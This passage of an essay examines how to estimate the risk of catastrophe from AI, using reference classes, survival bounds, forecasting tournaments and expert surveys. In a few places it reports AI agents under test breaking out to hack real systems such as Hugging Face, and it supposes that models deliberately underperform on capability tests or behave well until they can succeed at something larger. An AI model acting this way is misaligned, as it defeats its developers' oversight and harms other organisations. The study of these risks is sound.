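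More recent work hasn't settled how AI affects interest rates. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a continuing debate among Federal Reserve officials over how AI will affect the natural rate of interest, roughly the real rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Tariffs and government budgets also affect this rate, which makes any effect of AI harder to detect.

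Companies' spending on AI suggests much faster expected growth than bond yields do. Analysts expect the largest technology firms to roughly double their investment in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with it. They infer that investors expect rapid but very uncertain growth. But this spending reveals little about how safe investors think AI is, because an investor choosing between a data centre and a government bond can ignore futures in which everyone dies and both are worthless.

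## What history can and cannot show

Market prices carry little information about extinction, so many people look to the past for a base rate. In his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen, Alexander showed how easily they can find one that suits them. Someone who expects AI to go well can count about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, note that none killed humanity, and conclude that the risk is about 0%. Someone who fears AI can count about a dozen times that a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped it out, and conclude that the risk is about 100%. People on LessWrong call such exchanges "reference class tennis". Alexander didn't endorse either class. He thought that justifying a base rate takes as much argument as estimating the risk in any other way.

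The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning counts like these into probabilities. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule follows from treating every possible frequency as equally likely before looking at the cases. The same assumption gave a probability of 11/12 for another head after a coin of unknown bias had landed heads ten times in a row. The table applies the rule to Alexander's two classes and to variations on them.

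| Reference class | Cases (n) | Catastrophes (s) | Chance in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Inventions, counted more finely | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Successions, if the newcomer always wiped out its predecessor | 12 | 12 | 92.9% |
| Successions, if it did so three times | 12 | 3 | 28.6% |
| Successions, if it never did so | 12 | 0 | 7.1% |

Because no invention has killed everyone, a risk estimate based on past inventions depends only on how many the forecaster counts. Counting each major improvement to the steam engine as a separate invention, and doing the same for other technologies, might bring the total to a thousand. The estimated risk would then fall to 0.1% without any new evidence about AI.

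Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are alike, but inventions have become far more powerful over time. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, points out how implausible the atomic bomb would have seemed to anyone who didn't know the physics. The bomb destroyed a city by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said it would never go off. Most inventions before 1945 couldn't have killed everyone, so the fact that they didn't is very weak evidence about the safety of more powerful ones.

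### Did cleverer species wipe out their predecessors?

Alexander's list of successions was a quick counterexample, and it doesn't hold up well as palaeoanthropology. No species built its successor, whereas people are building AI. The hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) didn't replace each other one at a time either. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) estimates when 17 hominin species appeared and died out. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, which Alexander gives as predecessor and successor, overlapped by 0.2 to 1.3 million years, depending on how one dates them.

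Small-brained species could also last a long time after larger-brained ones appeared. *Homo naledi* had a brain about the size of an australopith's, according to *Homo naledi, a new species of the genus Homo*. *Homo naledi and Pleistocene hominin evolution in subequatorial Africa* (Berger, Hawks and colleagues, 2017) reports that its fossils date from about 236,000 to 335,000 years ago, when large-brained humans already lived in Africa.

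All but one of the 17 species are extinct, but this would be unsurprising even if none had ever harmed another. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) notes that over 99% of all species that ever existed have died out, and cites a median lifespan for hominin species of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. A species with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year has only a 14% chance of lasting two million years.

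Van Holstein and Foley looked for signs of competition in the timing of extinctions. Across all hominins, they found no clear link between extinctions and the number of species alive, which fits the view that climate mattered more. Within the genus *Homo*, they found that the extinction rate was, unusually, lower when more species were alive. They suggest that one innovative species may have replaced several others at about the same time, as *Homo sapiens* may have done. But they couldn't rule out that changes in climate produced the pattern.

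Neanderthals, the best-studied case, disappeared about 40,000 years ago, as modern humans were moving into their territory. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate, from 0 to 6, how much different causes had contributed. Demographic causes, such as small populations, averaged 3.41, environmental causes 3.08 and competition with modern humans 2.40. The researchers disagreed sharply about competition, so its low average doesn't mean the field has dismissed it.

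Newer evidence weakens one of the demographic explanations. The 2019 paper *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* used models to argue that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and chance might have been enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 27 late Neanderthals. They found no sign of mating between close relatives and no buildup of harmful mutations over time. Neanderthals may still have been too few to survive, but steady genetic decline now looks like a poor explanation, at least in northwestern Europe.

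Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans. They contributed 2–3% of the ancestry of people outside Africa today, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, or 1–2%, according to *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity*. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculate that repeated small migrations could have almost completely replaced the Neanderthals' genes over 10,000 to 30,000 years. Neanderthals could therefore have disappeared without anyone wiping them out. Humans and software cannot interbreed, so nothing similar could happen between them.

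Extinctions among animals other than hominins better support fears about AI. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, found that large carnivores died out faster as hominin brains grew, although extinctions also tracked changes in vegetation. More intelligent newcomers can harm the animals around them, but many species have lived alongside humans without dying out, so a fair count would give a figure well below 93%.

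### What would justify a reference class?

Better fossil evidence could make the count of successions more accurate, but it couldn't show that successions are the right cases to count. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a class of past events is useful to the extent that what produced those events resembles what will produce the new one. They borrow an example from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. By 2015 no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Each of these classes shares a real feature with a Greek exit, and Tetlock thinks such comparisons help forecasters.

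To estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such cases can teach general lessons, but not that they can justify a probability estimate.

AI resembles past inventions in that people design it, test it and can withdraw a faulty version. It would resemble a rival species if it pursued its own goals and could outwit whoever tried to stop it. Which resemblance matters more depends on how well developers can control AI systems' goals, the question MIRI and its critics were already arguing about. A forecaster who gives 90% weight to the inventions and 10% to the successions gets an overall risk of about 10%, the same as Ord's estimate. If she cuts the weight on successions to 1%, she gets about 2%. Her estimate depends almost entirely on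 the weights, and she cannot derive them from either class.

### What humanity's survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked a better-defined question, which was how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about 10%, so the rate is probably lower than that too. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

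A yearly limit of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 870 per century, far below Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, so it doesn't conflict with his estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit.

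The same method gives little reassurance about newer dangers. Humanity has survived 81 years since the first nuclear explosion. By the 10% standard, this rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 2.8%, or about 94% over a century. The method can't set any limit on the risk from AI systems that surpass people at most intellectual work, because they don't exist yet and there is no survival record to use.

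A record of survival may also look too reassuring because only survivors can examine it. If a thousand planets each had a 99% chance of losing all life before anyone evolved who could study their history, about ten would escape. The inhabitants of all ten would find no fatal disaster in their past. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy all observers. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) warned against treating the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years as evidence that such events are rare.

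Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They supposed that humans had to reach a further stage, such as language or science, before anyone could study the past. If the timing depended on luck, people who survived in a very dangerous world would mostly have reached that stage early, so their history would be short. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety, and in the simplest model the limits changed by less than a factor of two. The distortion becomes severe only if the stage always takes a very long and roughly fixed time to reach. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

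In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is needed. If the example also included a thousand safe planets, someone who found a history without fatal disasters could be on any of those or on one of the ten lucky ones, so she could be about 99% confident that her planet is safe. Survivors' records look cleaner than the danger warrants, but surviving is also evidence that the danger is low, and Thomas thinks the two effects cancel out.

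The example makes his case look easier than it is, because both kinds of planet exist. Suppose instead that either every planet is safe or every planet is dangerous. Someone will find a history without catastrophe in both cases, and philosophers disagree about whether she should treat her own existence as evidence of safety. The dispute matters less for disasters that leave survivors. If past technologies had often killed a tenth of humanity, people would have been around to record it.

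### How suddenly the world can change

Some people use economic history to judge whether AI could transform the world within a few years. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the past as a few long periods of fairly steady growth separated by abrupt accelerations. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry spread. Growth became nearly 280 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. If AI brought another jump like the first, the economy would double about every three weeks; if the jump were like the second, it would double about every three months.

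Two accelerations are too few to predict the size of a third, and there are no measurements of the hunter-gatherer economy. Hanson's figures also give no reason to think that AI will cause the next jump. They do show that a long period of steady growth is weak evidence against a sudden change, since growth had been slow for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

Many economists compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use but only after reorganising their work. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained most of the benefit of electricity only in the 1920s, though Thomas Edison had opened a power station in New York in 1882. At first, many owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. Productivity rose much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the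 work. Economists who forecast modest growth even with very capable AI expect similar delays.

Both accounts can be true of the past, because industrialisation sped up growth enormously even though each technology took decades to spread. How quickly AI spreads depends largely on whether people still have to do the reorganising. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but AI systems that surpass people at most work could presumably do such redesign themselves. A slow spread would give governments and companies more time to discover faults, while growth on Hanson's scale would leave them almost no time.

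### The record of long-range forecasts

Even if history contains relevant evidence, people may be bad at using it to forecast decades ahead. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, discusses a review he commissioned of old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Heinlein did poorly, but Karnofsky thought the overall record was good enough to undermine the common belief that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

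The software engineer Dan Luu was much more critical in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He examined well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil and Michio Kaku, and judged most of their predictions wrong. He also thought the grading in the review Karnofsky relied on was too generous. In Luu's view, the people who predicted well usually knew their subject in detail and learned from their mistakes, whereas many famous futurists applied one favourite idea to everything.

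Vague predictions leave room for this kind of disagreement. If someone predicted that machines would do the housework, a generous grader could point to dishwashers and a strict one to the chores people still do by hand. Accuracy also means little unless we know how surprising the predictions were. A futurist who is right 10% of the time about things an uninformed person would give a 1% chance knows something useful, though nobody should plan around any one of his predictions. Most of these writers didn't state probabilities, so reviewers can't check their calibration. Karnofsky's review gives some reason to listen to a careful argument about where AI is heading, but neither review supports trusting anyone's p(doom) to within a factor of ten.

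### Bounding a risk without precedents

People have sometimes assessed an unprecedented danger by calculation rather than from history. In 1942, during the American effort to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more nitrogen, until the reaction spread around the world. No past explosion could show whether this would happen, because none had been nearly hot enough.

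Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). A fire of this kind can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least about 1.6. They still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

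Their caution was reasonable, since nuclear physicists did make serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what its designers expected, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little. A risk estimate can't be more reliable than the calculation behind it. If a theory puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the theory is wrong and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom making the general point that the chance of error in a risk assessment often matters more than the risk it estimates.

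The physicists could at least reduce the question to comparing two quantities they knew how to estimate. For AI, the closest equivalent is to show that a system lacks some ability it would need to cause a catastrophe. For example, we can be confident that a chess program won't take over the world without estimating a probability. This gets harder as systems become more capable, because a system may have an ability and still fail a test for it. The testers may not have found the right way to bring it out, or the system may have deliberately done badly, as in the tests Ord described.

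### From small events to large ones

Frequent small events can let us estimate the chance of a catastrophe nobody has seen, as with asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how their frequency falls as impact energy rises. Scientists then extend that relationship to impacts too large and rare to have been observed. They estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe by using nuclear test data and physics to work out how much dust would darken the sky long enough for farming to collapse.

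Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list estimates that an asteroid at least one kilometre across hits Earth about every 500,000 years, and one at least five kilometres across about every 6 million years. At the same speed and density, a five-kilometre asteroid carries 125 times the energy of a one-kilometre one. Extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones works because both obey the same laws of motion, and observing them does not change their paths.

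In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their tests, most prominently when they hacked Hugging Face. These incidents could seem to be the small impacts that forecasters had lacked. They are better evidence than analogies with printing presses or Neanderthals because they involve the technology itself. They show that capable agents can get past limits their developers meant to enforce, and that this can affect other organisations.

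Nobody knows how quickly AI incidents become rarer as the damage grows. Suppose incidents that cause at least $1 million in damage happen ten times a year. If each tenfold increase in damage makes incidents ten times rarer, one that causes at least $1 trillion in damage, Carlsmith's threshold for a major disaster, would happen about once in 100,000 years. If each tenfold increase makes them only about three times rarer, it would happen about once a century. A handful of incidents can't show which rate of decline is right, or whether any single rate holds from hacks to disasters.

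Extrapolating from past incidents could overestimate or underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into one company faces little organised resistance, but one that tried to take over a country would have to defeat people who knew what it was doing. Developers also fix weaknesses after an incident, which should make similar ones rarer. But each new generation of systems is more capable, so the rate for this year's systems may not apply to next year's. And if an agent could tell that a small breach would get it shut down, it might behave well until it could succeed at something much larger, so a fall in the number of small incidents would not show that the risk of a large one had fallen.

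A theory that could predict AI catastrophes as physics predicts asteroid impacts would have to explain how often agents exceed their limits as they become more capable, how often this leads to harm, and how the harm grows when people and other AI systems resist. Researchers can study the first question by giving successive models the same tests. They would need to count all the test runs as well as the breaches, because three breaches in ten runs is a far higher rate than three in a million. The other two questions are harder to study, because a realistic test of whether an AI system could overpower a society would itself be dangerous.

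Without such a theory, the incidents can still change a forecaster's estimates. Suppose she thought that incidents like these were 90% likely by 2026 if advanced AI is hard to control, and 45% likely if it is easy. Seeing them should double her odds that it is hard, raising a probability of 10% to about 18%. A forecaster who blames the incidents on careless companies, and thought them equally likely either way, has no reason to change her estimate of how hard AI is to control. She might still raise her estimate of catastrophic risk, because the same companies may be just as careless with more capable systems.

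## What tournaments and expert surveys have found

Forecasters have to use their own judgment to decide how much an event such as a hack should raise their estimates. Whether such judgments are reliable decades ahead is partly an empirical question, and Philip Tetlock has spent much of his career studying it. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts from 284 political experts, including some forecasts for several years ahead. As a group, the experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue.

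Tetlock later identified superforecasters, who do much better, but mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Longer tests are rare because someone has to record the forecasts and then wait. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock collected forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues reported the results in 2023. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes in national borders.

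Some long-range forecasts carry information. But a nuclear weapons programme usually takes years, and specialists know which governments have started one, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about AI systems that don't exist yet. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right and near-term events are a poor guide to distant ones. That summer, researchers including Karger and Tetlock ran a tournament designed to get around these problems.

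### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or disease, though published accounts disagree about which group had 80 members and which had 89. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters discussed theirs with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and revised their answers. On the long-range questions, the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of other participants' answers.

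The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. "Extinction" here meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The superforecasters' median for a global catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%, so their medians suggest that such a catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors less than one time in five. Some participants argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people living in very remote places.

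When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters therefore didn't treat their 0.38% estimate as a reason not to worry about AI, though people sometimes cite it as one. A low estimate is consistent with a high priority because a 0.38% chance of losing 8.2 billion people amounts to about 31 million expected deaths.

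Months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing the evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier to do when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others would be. This pattern is consistent with bias, but also with an honest belief that AI will be dangerous only once it is much more capable.

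The discussions may also have been too poor to persuade anyone. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and said that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype. One other participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined in, and another said that someone had estimated that fewer than 100 people will ever live in the future.

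The experts weren't a neutral sample either, since 42% had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may have absorbed the movement's high estimates, or people who study these dangers may tend to meet others who care about them.

Scott Alexander reviewed the results in Astral Codex Ten when his estimate of extinction from AI was 33%. He couldn't attribute them to bad incentives or stupid forecasters, and felt some pressure to defer to the forecasters. But McCluskey's account of the arguments reassured him that the sceptics knew nothing he didn't, so he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. He later put it at 20%.

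### Three years later

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reviewed the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* It found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to AI's actual results on four tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

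| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

The four results are closely related, because a model that improves at competition mathematics usually improves at exams too. It is therefore safer to count them as little more than one result, which favours the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four. Multiplying the ratios in the last column would give about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the results are independent.

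That is a reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI will improve, but most of the dispute is about what happens afterwards. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI would match humans by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction rose only to 1%. So even superforecasters who concede they were wrong about the speed may stay well below the experts' 3%.

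The experts may also just expect fast progress in general. They were further off than the superforecasters about green technology, which improved more slowly than either group expected. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

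Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions asked about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Neither formula helps estimate the risk of extinction, because there is no trend to extend and a prediction of no change would be correct every year until extinction happened.

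The institute also checked whether people's scores on the 38 questions correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, for AI as well as for other dangers.

The study could have missed a real link between forecasting skill and long-run risk estimates, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and the participants were similar in ability. Suppose the true correlation between skill and low estimates of AI risk is 0.3. If luck affects scores so much that their correlation with skill is only 0.4, the study would on average find a correlation of 0.12 between scores and low estimates. With 169 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight.

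Still, the result weakens arguments that rely on a track record. Anyone who cites the 0.38% because it came from the people with the best records has to explain why those records didn't help on these questions, and why those forecasters did worse on AI. The experts' supporters can't appeal to accuracy either, since the most accurate participants didn't lean towards the experts' view. Alexander defended Samotsvety's 17% for an impeachment partly on the grounds that other good forecasters would independently reach a similar number, but for extinction from AI, groups that were equally good at forecasting gave medians that differed by a factor of eight.

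More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but they won't settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AI has reached human-level general intelligence, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

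Newer forecasts of AI progress may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing expert panel's forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was more than four-fifths of the predicted increase, with over seven months of the year left.

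### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a smaller, more intense discussion limited to AI. It recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

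In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported that the median estimated probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among participants worried about AI risk and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't what had changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected very capable AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by then, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would move far beyond that level, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and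 how well society would respond. The median estimate of the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly nineteen times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then. So the sceptics must expect most of these outcomes to come later, or to be less severe than an existential catastrophe. Many of them considered even their own low estimates worryingly high.

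The institute traced part of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. Each side had picked a reference class, and they can't determine from history how much weight each class deserves. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

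The worried group may not favor long arguments in general. One reader pointed out that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect things to continue can point to the record. The worried participants also argued that humanity would survive only if many things went right. Each side thought the other was relying on a long chain of events, as in the dispute over how to split Carlsmith's estimate into steps.

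The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who were swayed more by demonstrations than by theory, while a negative one would reassure the worried group. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair. The hacks of 2026 were roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, though breaking out of a test differs from copying oneself and resisting shutdown.

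Large disagreements are bound to have weak cruxes. Like Hickman's sceptic, someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and would move to 10% after some event can't consistently give that event more than a 1.2% chance. She would therefore expect her forecast to barely change. The same applies to a worried participant and events that would reassure him. Any event that would bring their forecasts together must seem very unlikely to at least one of them.

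A few weeks may be too little time to expect people to give up their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars in various fields who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI project's results were similar, but both of its groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. If people partly follow their peers, their forecasts are not fully independent, and twenty worried experts may provide much less evidence than twenty separate opinions.

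### Who answers, and what the question suggests

Surveys can reach many more people than a tournament, but they give each person less time to think. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and published a new edition in September 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One question asked for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%.

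About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted responded, compared with 17% in 2022. With 85% of responses missing, the survey alone can't establish the median for the whole field. The true median would be 0.1% if every nonrespondent would have said 0.1%, and 20% if they would all have said 20%. Neither is likely, but researchers who worry about AI may well be more willing to spend time on a survey about its future than those who think the whole subject is silly.

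Even a complete survey of the field might not measure informed opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. This may be because the arguments convince people who learn them. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and people who find the first argument weak may not read the rest.

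The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. AI Impacts asked some researchers specifically about extinction, or a similar loss of power, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. No one could consistently hold both views, because failing to control AI is only one way advances in AI could lead to extinction. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

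Predictions of when AI will arrive show an even larger effect. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a difference of 69 years is hard to justify.

Numbers in a question can also act as anchors, pulling people's answers towards them. The organisers of the 2022 tournament found an extreme case when they asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples of probabilities. These medians differ by a factor of 750,000, much more than the gap between Yudkowsky's estimate and that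 of almost any of his critics.

Experts and superforecasters think harder about such questions, but earlier estimates may still influence them. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%, not far from the experts' median of 3%. One participant, who put extinction at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above Ord's 10% because the material presented that figure as the pessimists' view. People who copied the structure of Carlsmith's argument and filled in their own numbers would also have tended to get results close to his.

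No format for asking people to estimate these risks is neutral. Percentages make 1% feel like the smallest possible answer, which pushes estimates of rare events up, while examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning push them down. Researchers can ask the question in several ways and report how much the answers vary. If they vary by a factor of ten, we shouldn't read much into the difference between one group's 1% and another's 3%.

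### A 2% risk, or 18 risks above 10%?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made between 19 May and 10 June by AI experts and superforecasters on the institute's standing panel. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if it progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

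An overall estimate would lie between the two. The economists in the growth survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress 47%, which leaves about 39% for slow progress. With those weights and an assumed 5% risk in the moderate scenario, the total is about 4.5%. Most of that comes from the moderate scenario because it is the most likely.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report far higher figures from 272 specialists in AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies take no additional measures. The highest figure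 was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The panel, by contrast, gave a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 a 0.08% chance with slow progress and a 1% chance with rapid progress.

Much of the difference comes from how "catastrophe" is defined. The panel defines it as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The Delphi study's threshold is one million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. If each tenfold increase in damage makes an event about three times rarer, as in one of the illustrations about AI incidents, an event that kills 820 million people would be about 25 times rarer than one that kills a million. That alone would reduce 21.5% to about 0.9%, which is within the panel's range.

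The scenarios also differ, since the panel's experts were predicting what would happen, including any efforts to prevent a disaster, while the 21.5% assumes no new efforts. When the Delphi experts assumed sensible and affordable precautions, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%.

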